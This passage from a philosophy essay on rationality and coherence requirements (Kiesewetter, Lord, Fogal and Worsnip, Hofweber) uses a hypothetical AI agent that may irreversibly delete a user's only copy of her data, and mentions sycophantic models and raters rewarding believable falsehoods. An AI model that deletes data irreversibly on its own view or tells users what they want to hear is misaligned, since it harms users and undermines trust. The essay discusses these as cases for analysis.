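0.59 + 0.40 = 0.99,

which is still incoherent. Schroeder acknowledges that weighing reasons drawn from inconsistent beliefs is complicated, and he leaves the matter for another occasion. A defender could add a rule that someone whose beliefs can't all be true must give one up, but that is very close to the kind of coherence requirement that the account was supposed to explain.

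### What makes a reason apparent

Parfit, Schroeder and Way hold, roughly, that a consideration is an apparent reason for you if you believe it and it would be a reason if it were true. Sylvan argues that this view is both too generous and too strict.

The standard definition of an apparent reason is too generous because you may be unable to see what your beliefs support. Suppose Jones knows that *p*, and *p* entails *q* by a proof that only the greatest logicians could follow. On this definition, Jones has an apparent reason to believe *q*. But if he believed *q* because of *p*, his belief would be a lucky guess, not rational.

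The definition is too strict because misleading evidence can make a consideration look like a reason when it wouldn't be one even if it were true. Sylvan imagines scientists who have good but misleading evidence that every F is G, when a law of nature guarantees that no F is G. They learn that a new object is F. It seems rational for them to treat this as a reason to believe that the object is G, though it is a conclusive reason to believe that it isn't.

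On Sylvan's own account, a consideration is an apparent reason for you to do something if it appears to you to be true, you feel drawn to treat it like a reason, and this pull comes from a competence. The competence is a disposition to treat considerations of that sort like reasons only when they would be reasons. Jones has no such competence with the difficult proof. The scientists are competent, but their circumstances mislead them, much as a gust can make a skilled archer miss. Bernie is in the same position, because he has ordinary good sense about drinks but the bar served him petrol.

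On Sylvan's account, an agent can treat something like a reason without having the concept of a reason. The agent only has to be disposed, roughly, to respond in most of the ways that would be appropriate if it were one. A hopeless reasoner could therefore have perfectly coherent beliefs and yet few apparent reasons. Sylvan accepts this, since he thinks that responding to apparent reasons is a stronger requirement than any coherence requirement. His account thus brings the subjective-reasons account closer to substantive rationality, as does Way's restriction to rational beliefs.

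### A technical sense of "normative"

Kiesewetter agrees with Way that an error theorist must deny claims about what would be a reason if your beliefs were true, but he thinks this makes such claims normative only in a technical sense. The error theorist must equally deny claims about what you would have reason to do if a random person's beliefs were true. Suppose a stranger across the bar believes, on no evidence, that there is a bomb under Bernie's stool. It is true that Bernie would have conclusive reason to run if the stranger were right, but Bernie can ignore this when deciding what to do.

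It is much harder to ignore what you ought to do relative to your own beliefs or evidence. Parfit discusses a case in which floodwater is rising and 100 miners are in one of two shafts, but you don't know which. If you flood one shaft, you are equally likely to save them all or kill them all. If you flood both, you will certainly save 90. It seems you ought to flood both. Kiesewetter argues that only actual reasons could explain why this "ought" matters to your decision when the stranger's belief doesn't matter to Bernie's. He concludes that your evidence helps determine what you really have decisive reason to do.

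Perhaps a person's apparent reasons matter because they give people actual reasons to praise or criticise her. This fits Schroeder's view that blame depends on the subjective "ought", and the claim in *Rationality, Appearances, and Apparent Facts* (González de Prado Salas 2018) that to call someone irrational is to criticise her personally for how she responded. But Kiesewetter replies that someone deciding which mine shafts to flood wants to know what to do, not how people should judge her afterwards.

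Sylvan (2021) answers more directly by arguing that we have real duties to respect reasons, which explain why people deserve blame for going against apparent reasons. Suppose a driver swerves to hit what she takes to be a child but is actually a scarecrow. She hurts nobody, but she shows contempt for what looked to her like an overwhelming reason not to swerve. If she thereby violates a real duty, her apparent reasons matter in more than a technical sense. This would also explain why a stranger's beliefs don't matter in the same way, since Bernie shows no disrespect for reasons by ignoring a belief he doesn't share.

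This answer meets Kiesewetter's demand for something actual, but it gives up what made Way's position attractive, which was that rationality could be normative without giving anyone reasons. It also brings back a mild form of bootstrapping. Bernie's mistake is competent, so he would seem to have a real duty that favours sipping petrol. A defender can reply that the danger of drinking petrol far outweighs the duty, but that will not satisfy people who think Bernie has no reason at all to drink.

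### The folder again

If the disk-space agent's belief-like states count as beliefs, it believes that the folder holds only temporary files and that deleting the folder is the only way to free the space its user asked for. If both beliefs were true, the agent would presumably have conclusive reason to delete the folder. So if rational requirements apply to the agent, the simple subjective-reasons account implies that rationality requires the deletion both in version A and in version B, where the agent has overlooked the log about the user's data. The transparency account has the same result, but only because the agent also believes that it ought to delete the folder.

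The accounts disagree if we remove that last state, so that the agent, like Bernie, has no view about reasons. Only the simple subjective-reasons account then implies that rationality requires the agent to delete the files, because on that account its beliefs about the files and the disk space are enough.

They can also disagree about version B once Way restricts the requirement to rational beliefs. If the overlooked log makes the agent's view of the folder irrational, rationality no longer requires the deletion. But Way explains rational belief in terms of the agent's other mental states, and none of the agent's belief-like states reflects the log. The restriction therefore changes the verdict on version B only if having the log in its context also counts as a mental state, perhaps something like a perceptual appearance. Otherwise, the agent's beliefs are as rational in B as in A.

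| Case | Transparency account | Simple subjective-reasons account | Restricted to rational beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | Requires deletion | Requires deletion | Requires deletion |
| Version B | Requires deletion | Requires deletion | Requires deletion only if the overlooked log leaves the agent's beliefs rational |
| Version A, with no view about reasons or "ought" | Requires nothing | Requires deletion | Requires deletion |

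Schroeder's weighing of reasons could change the result even in version A. The agent has a credence of 0.03 that the folder holds something other than temporary files. If it also represents deletion as permanent, that small chance is a subjective reason to ask the user first, which might outweigh the reasons for deleting the folder immediately. On the transparency account, the 3% chance makes no difference once the agent believes it has conclusive reason to delete.

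The requirement itself does not give the agent a genuine reason to delete the folder on any of these versions. If the folder held only temporary files, that would be a conclusive reason to delete it, but it doesn't. Unlike Bernie, though, the agent may have some real reason to do what it intends, if it can have reasons at all, because deleting the folder would free the space that the user asked for. But that reason comes from the user's request and the size of the folder, not from the agent's beliefs or any requirement of rationality, and the loss of her only copy of the data far outweighs it. If Sylvan is right about respect, the agent might also have a duty not to disregard its apparent reasons, but only if an AI system can owe respect to reasons.

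## The view that only available reasons bind

On the transparency account and the simple subjective-reasons account, what rationality requires depends on what the agent believes. Benjamin Kiesewetter, in *The Normativity of Rationality* (2017), and Errol Lord, in *The Importance of Being Rational* (2018), argue that it depends on the agent's evidence instead. They hold that being rational is responding correctly to available reasons, and that there are no separate requirements to be coherent. On their view, an incoherent person is irrational because at least one of her attitudes goes against her available reasons.

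Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, use two versions of Williams's petrol case to separate evidence from belief. In one, a barman serves you petrol that looks and smells like gin and tonic. In the other, the glass is in a mechanic's garage and smells of petrol, but you believe it contains gin and tonic. The cases differ only in your evidence, since you have the same belief in both and drinking would harm you in both. Your evidence favours drinking in the bar and not drinking in the garage, which fits what most people would call rational. Drinking in the garage is irrational even if all your attitudes fit together.

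### Why the question "why be rational?" lapses

A review of *The Normativity of Rationality* in the journal *Mind* summarises Kiesewetter's case against coherence requirements, which runs roughly as follows:

1. To call someone irrational is to criticise her personally.
2. Such criticism is correct only if she had decisive reason not to respond as she did.
3. So people always have decisive reason to do what rationality requires.
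4. People do not always have a reason to be coherent.
5. So rationality does not require coherence as such.

Line 4 relies on the bootstrapping problem and on the lack of a good answer to Kolodny's challenge. One could accept line 4 and still hold that rationality requires coherence, by giving up line 3. Kiesewetter replies that it is unclear what a rational requirement would be if people might have no reason to meet it.

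If rationality only ever requires what your available reasons require, then someone who asks "why be rational?" is asking what reason you have to do what you already have decisive reason to do. You don't need a further reason for that. But Worsnip (2018), reviewing Kiesewetter's *The Normativity of Rationality*, points out that several philosophers in the debate had stipulated that "rationality" meant coherence. They wanted to know whether there is a reason to be coherent, and using the word differently doesn't answer that question. Kiesewetter therefore also has to explain why incoherent people seem irrational.

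Kiesewetter also claims that available reasons are the only reasons there are. Eva Schmidt (2019), reviewing *The Normativity of Rationality*, describes one of his arguments for this claim, which resembles his argument about the 100 miners. Jill, a doctor, has one medicine that will relieve her patient's skin complaint. She has two others, one of which would cure it and one of which would kill the patient, but she can't tell which is which. It therefore seems that she ought to give the first. On Kiesewetter's view, the fact that a particular medicine would cure the patient is not a reason for Jill to give it, because that fact is not part of her evidence.

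### The guarantee thesis

Kiesewetter and Lord explain incoherence by what is now often called the guarantee thesis. On this thesis, whenever someone's attitudes are incoherent, at least one of them lacks sufficient support from her available reasons. Not having an attitude, such as an intention, also counts as an attitude here.

Suppose a man believes he ought to see a dentist but doesn't intend to. If his evidence gives him decisive reason to go, he lacks an intention he has decisive reason to form. If it doesn't, he has decisive reason not to believe that he ought to go. He has gone wrong either way, and his sister can know this without knowing anything about his teeth. The thesis thus explains how people can recognize incoherence without first working out what anyone's reasons are.

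The second half of that argument assumes that evidence can't mislead people about what their evidence supports, but Worsnip thinks it can. Suppose a nurse correctly works out a dose from a chart, and a normally reliable colleague then tells her, falsely, that she has taken a drug that ruins people's arithmetic. The chart may still support her answer, while her colleague's word supports the belief that she has no good grounds for it. If so, her evidence supports an incoherent combination of beliefs. Kiesewetter rejects such conflicts, but Worsnip complains that he does little more than call them "disturbing" and "absurd".

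One of Kiesewetter's own arguments may commit him to a conflict of this kind. He uses Setiya's argument about attitudes that an agent can't give up. In this case, a smoker can't give up his intention to smoke or his belief that he must buy cigarettes to do so. If the smoker ought to be coherent, he ought to intend to buy cigarettes. Kiesewetter finds this unacceptable and says that the smoker ought not to intend to buy them. But Kiesewetter also holds that people ought to do something only if they can, so the smoker's reasons can't require him to drop the intention to smoke. Worsnip concludes that the smoker would then do everything his reasons require by being incoherent.

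### When more than one attitude is permissible

The guarantee also seems to fail when reasons leave a choice. Suppose your evidence permits a credence of either 0.60 or 0.61 in *p*, and so either 0.40 or 0.39 in not-*p*. You have a credence of 0.61 in *p* and 0.40 in not-*p*. Your evidence permits each of these, but

0.61 + 0.40 = 1.01,

so together they are incoherent. Worsnip gives a similar example about preferences. If three dishes are delicious in different ways, you may prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, or the third to the first, but it is incoherent to have all three preferences at once.

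One reply is that evidence never leaves this kind of choice. If it supports exactly one credence in *p*, and the matching credence in not-*p*, the two supported credences must add up to 1. Yours add up to 1.01, so at least one of them lacks support. This restores the guarantee, but it is hard to believe that a forecaster's evidence about rain in three weeks always fixes a single number. Worsnip notes that Kiesewetter's explanations assume there are no permissive cases, and that Kiesewetter doesn't defend this assumption in general.

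According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, another possible reply is that your evidence supports an imprecise credence, here a range from 0.60 to 0.61, and not any exact number within it. Then both of your exact credences lack support, but so do those of a neighbour with credences of 0.61 in *p* and 0.39 in not-*p*. She has made as many mistakes as you have, so this reply doesn't explain what is wrong with your credences but not hers.

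Lord has suggested that adopting one attitude can change your reasons for another. Once you have a credence of 0.61 in *p*, perhaps your reasons permit only a credence of 0.39 in not-*p*. This gives the right result, but your evidence about *p* is the same as before, and it is unclear how picking a number could change what that evidence supports.

The same difficulty arises for intentions in the supermarket example. The trip is optional, and you intend to go but don't intend to cycle, which is your only way of getting there. Kolodny and Lord both suggest that your reasons only permitted cycling before you decided to go, and that deciding to go makes them require it. This claim is milder than the one that gave Ava a reason to intend to end human life, because it can apply only to means that were already permissible. But it still lets an intention create a requirement that your other reasons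 didn't support.

Kiesewetter's solution is different. He thinks that people who intend an end but not the means risk wasting effort. For example, you might write a shopping list and look for your bags, then never leave the house. So you usually have an economic reason either to decide to cycle or to give up the trip.

This explains why such incoherence is usually a bad idea, but it doesn't save the guarantee. The reason counts against the combination of attitudes rather than any one of them, and it can be outweighed or absent. If you were never going to prepare for the trip, you would waste nothing. Kiesewetter accepts that means-end incoherence isn't irrational in such cases. Worsnip objects that Kiesewetter has no similar explanation for credences and preferences. If Kiesewetter extended this one to them, he would be explaining coherence by its practical benefits, an approach he rejects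 elsewhere in the book.

### Two kinds of rationality

Fogal and Worsnip think the guarantee thesis is false, but their main argument doesn't depend on that. Their character Tom, like Ali, believes that he is Superman but that he can't fly. His brother Tim also believes that he is Superman, and concludes that he can fly.

Tom has one belief that goes against his evidence, that he is Superman. Tim has two, because he also believes that he can fly. If rationality were only a matter of responding to evidence, Tim would be less rational than Tom in every respect. Yet Tim's beliefs fit together, while Tom's belief that he is Superman conflicts with his belief that he can't fly. Learning that Tom thinks he can't fly seems to reveal a second fault in him, although his evidence supports that belief.

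Credences can have the same feature. Suppose the evidence supports credences of exactly 0.60 in *p* and 0.40 in not-*p*. Someone with credences of 0.61 and 0.40 has one wrong and is incoherent, while someone with 0.61 and 0.39 has both wrong but is coherent.

Fogal and Worsnip conclude that structural and substantive rationality are both real and that neither reduces to the other, a view called dualism about rationality. On this view, Tom has two faults, one structural and one substantive. The view also applies to a woman who intends to count the blades of grass in her garden, for no pleasure or purpose, but can't be bothered to keep track of the number. She has no good reason to count the grass, and so none to keep track, but there is still something wrong with intending to count and not intending to keep track.

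Kiesewetter can partly accommodate Tom. He reserves the word "irrational" for people whose attitudes guarantee a failure to respond to reasons, since many small failures don't deserve it. Tom's attitudes guarantee such a failure, but Tim's might not, and it would be strange if believing that you are Superman and can fly were not irrational. Worsnip points out that Kiesewetter could also call a single large failure irrational, but would then have two separate standards, which is close to dualism. The review in *Mind* adds that some attitudes guarantee a failure only through a very obscure chain of entailments, and people who miss it don't seem irrational in the way that Tom does.

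Dualism has problems too. It leaves open what reason there is to be coherent, which Kiesewetter's view was designed to avoid. It also lets the two kinds of rationality conflict, as they may for the nurse. Such conflicts are rarer if coherence requirements have wide scope, because Tom can then become coherent by dropping the belief that he is Superman, which is also what his evidence favours.

### Dessert at the banquet

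If requirements of coherence could conflict, that would support the view that there are no such requirements. In *Rationality is not coherence*, Heinzelmann argues that the enkratic requirement can conflict with another of Broome's requirements, persistence of intention. If you intend to do something and nothing cancels the intention, persistence requires that you later either still intend to do it or be considering whether to.

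Heinzelmann imagines a dieter whose boss has invited her to a banquet and who must choose her meal at lunchtime. She believes that she ought to skip dessert, but she gives in to temptation and orders it. Changing the order would be difficult and rude, so she also believes that she ought not to reconsider. By dinnertime, her beliefs and intentions are the same, and three requirements seem to apply:

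- She believes that she ought to skip dessert, so the enkratic requirement tells her to intend to skip it.
- She believes that she ought not to reconsider, so the enkratic requirement tells her to intend not to.
- She intended at lunchtime to have dessert, so persistence tells her either to intend to have it or to reconsider.

If she keeps both beliefs and doesn't reconsider, she can meet these requirements only by intending both to have dessert and to skip it. On a wide-scope reading, she could drop one of the beliefs, but her evidence may support both, since the menu lists the calories and her host is watching her expectantly.

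The conflict isn't quite strict. The enkratic requirement is that she *intend* not to reconsider, and she could intend this and still reconsider. Heinzelmann must therefore also assume that a rational person carries out her intentions.

One could also limit the persistence requirement to intentions that people formed rationally, which would exclude the order for dessert. Heinzelmann objects that it can be rational to stick with an intention that one formed irrationally. In an example from Bratman, someone irrationally chooses one of two concerts, sets off, reconsiders on the way, and sticks with his choice because that concert is now nearer. But the limited requirement would still allow him to do this without requiring it, so the objection doesn't seem to defeat the proposal.

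In Heinzelmann's other example, which doesn't involve a change over time, Agamemnon believes that, all things considered, he ought to sacrifice his daughter, and also that he ought not to. The enkratic requirement then seems to demand incompatible intentions. According to Heinzelmann, Broome accepts that Agamemnon can't be rational while he holds both beliefs, but she thinks the beliefs may be an entirely reasonable response to a terrible situation.

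Heinzelmann recommends weighing reasons instead. The dieter should compare the harm to her health with the risk of offending her host, whatever she intended at lunchtime. Fogal and Worsnip can agree, because they accept requirements to respond to reasons as well as requirements of coherence. The argument is a greater problem for Broome, who thinks rationality consists only in coherence.

### What makes a reason available

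Lord holds that a fact is an available reason only if you are in a position to know it, but he thinks this isn't enough. In his example, a waiter tells Lois that her fish contains salmonella, but she eats it because a renowned food scientist has told her that salmonella is harmless. She knows the fact that counts against eating the fish, yet she doesn't seem irrational. Lord therefore adds the practical condition that you must also be in a position to use your knowledge of how to treat the fact as a reason. You have that knowledge only if you are disposed to respond to the fact as a reason.

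Fogal and Worsnip reply with the case of Lewis, who hears the same news from the waiter. Lewis thinks that all bacteria are harmless because they are natural, although spoiled food has made him ill before and he knows that scientists disagree. It seems clearly irrational for him to eat the fish. But if he is not disposed to treat the salmonella as a reason not to eat it, Lord's practical condition excuses him. It could even excuse his belief about bacteria, if he is equally unmoved by the evidence against it. A person would then escape criticism by being completely insensitive to evidence, even though that seems to make him more irrational.

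Lord replies that people who lack any such disposition would be very odd. Fogal and Worsnip think a conspiracy theorist might lack it, if he treats whatever scientists tell him as evidence for the opposite. If even a faint disposition is enough, Lois may have one too.

Fogal and Worsnip suggest that reasons usually come in clusters of facts. The fact that there is salmonella in the fish counts against eating it only together with the fact that salmonella is harmful. Lois isn't in a position to know the second fact, but Lewis has plenty of evidence for it, so there is no need for a practical condition. Fogal and Worsnip admit that they can't say exactly how much of a cluster must be available to someone. They think we may have to judge the person's evidence as a whole.

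### The overlooked log

The disk-space agent has the same coherent attitudes in both versions of the example, so neither the transparency account nor the simple subjective-reasons account distinguishes them. Kiesewetter's and Lord's view can distinguish them, because the agent's context includes the log about the user's data only in version B. If the log is part of the agent's evidence, and the agent can have reasons at all, its available reasons in version B require it to give up its view of the folder and to delete nothing.

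In version A, the remaining 3% chance may give the agent decisive reason to ask the user first, much as Jill has decisive reason to choose the safer medicine. But if the agent couldn't ask and had to act at once, its available reasons might favour deletion. If they did, Kiesewetter's view would imply that the agent ought to delete the user's only copy of her data, because nothing in its evidence revealed what the folder contained. Anyone who thinks that facts beyond an agent's evidence can be reasons will reject this.

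Kiesewetter and Lord developed their theories for people, so saying what evidence an AI system has requires further argument. According to Eva Schmidt, Kiesewetter takes a person's evidence to include the facts she knows or can access internally and how things appear to her.

There is a good case for counting text in a system's context as available. The agent doesn't have to go and find the log, which is like a page lying open on someone's desk. One could object that none of the agent's belief-like states reflects the log, just as a person may fail to register something in front of her eyes. A reasonable test of whether the log was within reach is whether the same system could report the log's contents if asked. The case for counting the log would be weaker if it were buried in so much text that the system couldn't pick it out. But a system that picked out the log and dismissed it as irrelevant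 would be more like Lewis, and its insensitivity wouldn't excuse it.

The log might also be a forgery, in which case the agent couldn't know that the user had moved her data, because she hadn't. Kiesewetter suggests that appearances can serve as backup evidence. If a mother sees her son drowning, and a deceived duplicate of her hallucinates the same scene, he thinks the duplicate's experience gives her an equally strong reason to intend to jump in. Schmidt doubts that the reasons are equally strong. If the mother knew that her daughter was drowning in a nearby pond, that would outweigh a mere probability that her son was drowning in the pool. By analogy, a forged log might give the agent a slightly weaker reason not to delete the folder than a genuine one would, but still a strong enough one.

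Facts stored in a system's weights are harder to classify. Suppose the agent learned in training that a certain program keeps permanent files in a folder called "temp". It would say so if asked, but it doesn't use the fact when clearing the disk. It seems fair to count the fact as available, since the agent is like a person who knows something but fails to think of it. If only a very unusual prompt could elicit the fact, it would be more like something a person had forgotten. The line between these cases is blurry, as it is in human memory.

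Information that an agent could get by using a tool is not yet part of its evidence. Suppose the log is not in the agent's context but is stored on the laptop, where a single command would display it. The agent doesn't have the log as evidence, just as a doctor who hasn't ordered a blood test doesn't have the result. But the agent may well have evidence that it could run the command, that doing so would take almost no effort and that it couldn't undo the deletion. Together, these facts are a strong reason to look before deleting. If the agent deleted the folder without looking, its view of the folder would fit its evidence, but its action would go against its available reasons.

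## Whether coherence norms apply to AI systems at all

The verdicts on the disk-space agent so far all depend on the assumption that requirements of rationality can apply to it. If they can, contradictory states make the agent irrational, as they would a person. Otherwise the agent is arational, and contradictory states in it are no more a failing than a contradiction between two books on a shelf. Anyone who finds a contradiction in an AI system needs to know which description fits before criticising the system itself and not just its developers.

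Hofweber and colleagues argue that coherence norms, their name for coherence requirements, apply to some language models and not to others. They reject one quick argument for this, which is that models must have beliefs because they seem to know things, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and whatever you know, you believe. But people can also learn from things that carry information without knowing or believing it, such as dictionaries and animal tracks in the snow.

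Their own argument grants that a model's internal states represent the world, which some critics deny, and asks what would make such a state a belief. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness, so that being false is enough to make it defective.
2. If a model has learned only to predict text, the standard for its states is how well they help it predict that text, so none of them is a belief.
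3. Training for truthfulness, perception, or text chosen for its truth can give some of a model's states truth as their standard.
4. Inconsistent beliefs can't all be true, so they conflict with that standard.
5. So the norm of consistency applies to models that have such states.

### Truth as the standard for belief

Line 1 rests on a contrast between believing and imagining. If you aren't the head chef of a French restaurant, nothing is wrong with imagining that you are, but a belief that you are would be defective even if it made you a more confident cook.

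Philosophers often express this by saying that belief aims at truth, but they disagree about what that means. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* lists several readings, on which the aim might be something the believer intends, a function that regulates how her mind works, a norm that she should believe only truths, or the value of believing them. Hofweber and colleagues mostly write about what a state is "supposed to do" or its function. That reading suits AI systems, since a state can have a function in a system that intends nothing, but a function gives less direct support than a norm would for the claim that the system has a reason.

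One could instead drop the standard and count as a belief whatever helps to predict behaviour in the way beliefs do. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether an observer could predict a model's responses to new prompts from a single hidden quantity, inferred from the model's outputs and read as a degree of belief. They found that this works for highly capable models, which is good evidence that talk of belief is useful. But the quantity could predict a model's answers equally well whether or not falsehood counted as a defect in it, so the finding doesn't establish the standard that line 1 requires.

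### Models that only predict text

Line 2 covers even a model that builds a detailed representation of the world to predict what people write. Suppose most writers repeat the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. A state that represents the myth as true may help the model predict their next words, and if it does, the state is functioning properly. Accuracy usually helps with prediction, but on this view it is only a means to prediction.

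But one could say much the same about people. Natural selection favoured brains that helped our ancestors reproduce. If the process that shaped a state sets its standard, then the standard for human beliefs is reproductive success, and nothing is wrong with a comforting falsehood that helps people have children. Sekatskaya (2026) makes a related complaint in *Against Coercion*. She thinks people who dismiss language models as mere text predictors confuse the training objective with the mechanism the network uses to achieve it.

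Hofweber and colleagues could answer that human beliefs acquired the more specific function of being true because they help people survive by being true. But a model's representations of the world also help it predict text largely by being accurate. A better answer may be that an animal acts on its beliefs and suffers when they are false, whereas training penalises a text predictor only for predicting the wrong words. This difference is real, but it is unclear why it should determine which states are beliefs.

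### Three ways to acquire the standard

According to Hofweber and colleagues, the most common source of a truth standard is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers adjust the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. If raters favor truthful answers, the states that produce those answers may come to have truth as part of their function.

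Hofweber and colleagues themselves worry that raters can reward only what they *think* is true. When a rater can't tell a truth from a convincing falsehood, both earn the same reward, so training favours states that produce believable answers. One can reply that children also learn from teachers who praise what they take to be true, and nobody concludes that children have no beliefs. But children also learn from contact with the world, so a child who is wrong about where the table is will find out by bumping into it, whatever her teacher thinks.

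Perception is meant to connect a model's states to the world. A camera could make those states respond to what is in front of the camera, as long as the images come from the model's surroundings. Training on pictures from comic books wouldn't be enough. Human perception raises a similar doubt, since our senses show us how things appear. Hofweber and colleagues leave open exactly what connection to the truth a belief needs.

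The remaining source is text that developers select because it is true. Hofweber and colleagues insist that the text must be true by design, not by accident. Suppose two laboratories train identical models on the same encyclopedia, one because its articles are accurate and the other because they are neatly formatted. Oddly, perhaps only the first model would then have beliefs, even though both end up with the same weights and give the same answers. Functions often depend on history, as the difference between a banknote and a perfect forgery does, but Hofweber and colleagues want rationality to help explain and predict what models do, and a difference in the developers' motives explains nothing about how these two models behave.

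The disk-space agent is also a hard case. If its developers rewarded it only for finishing tasks, an accurate view of the folder would help it earn the reward, just as an accurate picture of the world helps a text predictor predict text. By the reasoning in line 2, its view of the folder would then not be a belief. To have a belief about the folder, the agent would also need either some training in truthfulness, which most commercial models get, or something that counts as perceiving the contents of the drive.

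### From truth to coherence

One reason to doubt that a model with beliefs should be consistent is that its training text is full of contradictions, and a good model of contradictory text might be expected to contradict itself. People, by contrast, learn from a world that contains no contradictions. Hofweber and colleagues accept this argument for models that have only learned to predict text, but they may concede too much. A historian can learn from witnesses who contradict each other without contradicting herself, by keeping track of who said what, and a model could do the same.

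Line 4 has a different weakness. If a model believes both *p* and not-*p*, exactly one of those beliefs is false. By the standard of truth, that belief is a mistake, but the other one isn't, and it seems the combination isn't either. A model that became consistent by dropping the true belief would do worse by that standard. This is close to Kiesewetter's and Lord's view that an incoherent person's mistake lies in one of her attitudes, not in how they fit together.

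The argument for coherent credences is stronger because it shows a defect in the combination of credences. It uses the Brier score to measure inaccuracy. The score is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the truth value of its claim, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. James Joyce proved in 1998 that if your credences break the probability axioms, some other set of credences obeys the axioms and has a lower score whatever the facts turn out to be. If your credences are coherent, no other set is guaranteed to score lower.

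The simpler file-clearing system, for example, has a credence of 0.97 that the folder holds only temporary files and 0.10 that it doesn't. Subtracting 0.035 from each credence makes them sum to 1.

| Credences | Score if the files are all temporary | Score if they are not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 and 0.10 (incoherent) | 0.01090 | 1.75090 |
| 0.935 and 0.065 (coherent) | 0.00845 | 1.74845 |
| 0.97 and 0.03 (the disk-space agent) | 0.00180 | 1.88180 |

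In both columns, the coherent pair in the second row is more accurate than the incoherent pair, so a system that aims at accuracy can fault the incoherent pair without looking in the folder. But a coherent system can still be less accurate than an incoherent one. The folder holds the user's research data, so the disk-space agent, though coherent, is further from the truth than the incoherent system.

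Both arguments concern beliefs held at a single time, regardless of how the model acquired them. If an engineer edits a model to believe that Paris is in Italy, it should no longer believe that Paris is in France. But Hofweber and colleagues deny that norms for revising beliefs in light of evidence apply to present language models, because they think nobody has yet explained what evidence is for such a model. They also set intentions aside. The means-end and enkratic requirements, which most directly concern an agent about to delete a folder, would need a different argument because intentions aren't true or false.

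A model that contradicts itself may also not be at fault. Developers train most models first to predict text that contains contradictions and then to be truthful. When such a model contradicts itself, it may be violating the norm of coherence or meeting the demand to match its training data. Hofweber and colleagues think researchers can tell which only by training models on text whose inconsistency they control.

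### A function is not yet a reason

Suppose the argument succeeds and an inconsistent model isn't working as it should. This standard comes from the function of the model's states, so it may give the model no more reason to be coherent than a heart has to beat steadily. Users and developers may still have reasons to want the model to be coherent.

Hofweber and colleagues conclude that the norms of rationality apply to truthfully trained models just as they apply to people. Even if they are right, models might have no reason to be coherent. Kolodny denies that the norms give people such a reason, and his doubts and Broome's apply equally to models.

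Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, hold that an AI system is trustworthy if it meets its function-based obligations. On this approach, a navigation system has an obligation to find good routes, and a system whose function includes having true beliefs might have an obligation to avoid contradictions. But it is hard to explain why a system is obliged to perform its function. A program written to steal passwords would be obliged to steal them, and its author would have created that obligation just by writing it. This is the bootstrapping problem again, with the designer's purpose in place of Ava's belief. One can avoid this result by saying that the program has to steal passwords only in the sense that it must do so to be a good example of its kind. But a requirement in that sense may not provide a reason. A man today has to give up bell-bottoms to be fashionable,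 but he may have no reason to give them up.

Developers can hold a system to a standard without settling these questions. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) proposes explicit norms for how AI systems weigh sources and express confidence, and it applies them to observable behaviour whether or not the systems have beliefs. A developer could likewise require consistent answers. The reasons for this requirement, such as the harm that contradictory advice does to users, would then be reasons for the developer.

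To show that a coherence norm gives an AI system itself a reason, one would have to show that the norm is in some way the system's own. Several writers took up that question in 2026, though most were more concerned with responsibility than coherence.

### Commitments that survive pressure

In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) argues that a system can make a norm its own by being committed to it, and that observers can test for this without reading its beliefs. A commitment is more than a tendency, since being likely to become hooked on social media doesn't commit someone to scrolling. A person who does too little about climate change may still be committed to doing more if she accepts criticism and tries to improve.

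Fleig-Goldstein claims that a system has a commitment if and only if it has what he calls a meta-reflective capacity. A system has this capacity towards a goal if it keeps doing as well as its limits allow when those limits change, switching strategy where necessary. The limits include time, memory and, for a language model, misleading text in its context.

Commitments come in degrees. Suppose one vegan would eat meat only if she were starving, and another would also eat it to avoid awkwardness at dinner. The first is more committed, because only some of the conditions that defeat the second's commitment defeat hers. If a third vegan would eat meat only to avoid awkwardness, we can't rank her against the first this way.

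Fleig-Goldstein thinks that language models already have limited commitments to rational norms. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, would answer that 3 + 3 is 6 but often agree that it was 7 if the user said so. Its successor, GPT-4, stuck to 6. Many image generators did worse. When asked for a room with no elephant, they drew an elephant, apologised when the user complained, and drew another one.

One could test for a commitment to coherence in the same way. A tester might show a system two of its answers that contradict each other and see whether it withdraws one, then insist that both are correct, or give it less time to think. If the system kept resolving such contradictions under varied pressure, it would be doing more than repeating a trained phrase. The arithmetic example alone is weaker evidence, because a habit of never changing answers to sums under pressure would produce the same result.

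The test is also very easy to pass to a small degree, because the tester chooses the goal. A stream that flows around rocks would have a commitment to reaching lower ground, and a smart toaster that orders its own bread would have a commitment to making toast. Fleig-Goldstein accepts both results, but he calls these commitments extremely weak and denies that they make the toaster a responsible agent.

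That reply is harder to maintain when applied to reasons, because he also accepts that a commitment is a reason to act in certain ways. If the stream's commitment is of the same kind as ours, the stream would seem to have a reason to flow downhill. And if Ava tried resourcefully enough to end human life, her commitment would give her a reason to continue. He can say that commitments give reasons only to responsible agents, but then something other than commitment has to explain why those agents have reasons. The test may still be a good way to tell the irrational from the arational. Unlike an ordinary toaster, a system that detects its own contradictions and works to remove them is regulating itself by a standard of coherence.

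### Optimised systems

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that no amount of such behaviour could be enough. On this view, a system can be governed by norms only if it treats some boundaries as not open to trade and can halt because it is about to cross one. Training with human feedback reduces everything of value to a single score. If accuracy is worth 100 points, a system that maximises the score will give it up for 101 points' worth of user satisfaction. Because such a system always moves to whatever scores higher, it never stops on the ground that a step is forbidden.

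Sarma's argument depends on the premise that maximising an objective determines every change of state in the running system. This fairly describes how training selects weights, but not how the resulting policy works. In ordinary use, nothing computes a reward. The network converts the text so far into probabilities for the next token, a word or part of a word, and software draws one. Even software that always picks the most probable token is not picking by reward. The small network that learned to go left will still go left after someone swaps the rewards, so it isn't making trade-offs to raise its score. The premise would fit better if a system scored several possible answers with a reward model as it ran and gave the user the highest-scoring one.

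Sarma answers the objection that people are also products of optimisation by saying that natural selection shaped human minds but doesn't govern them from moment to moment. The same seems true of training and a neural network. Sekatskaya points out that engineers write the algorithm that adjusts the weights, but not the concepts and rules the network ends up with. Sarma limits the thesis to systems that an objective determines completely, so it may not apply to ordinary language models.

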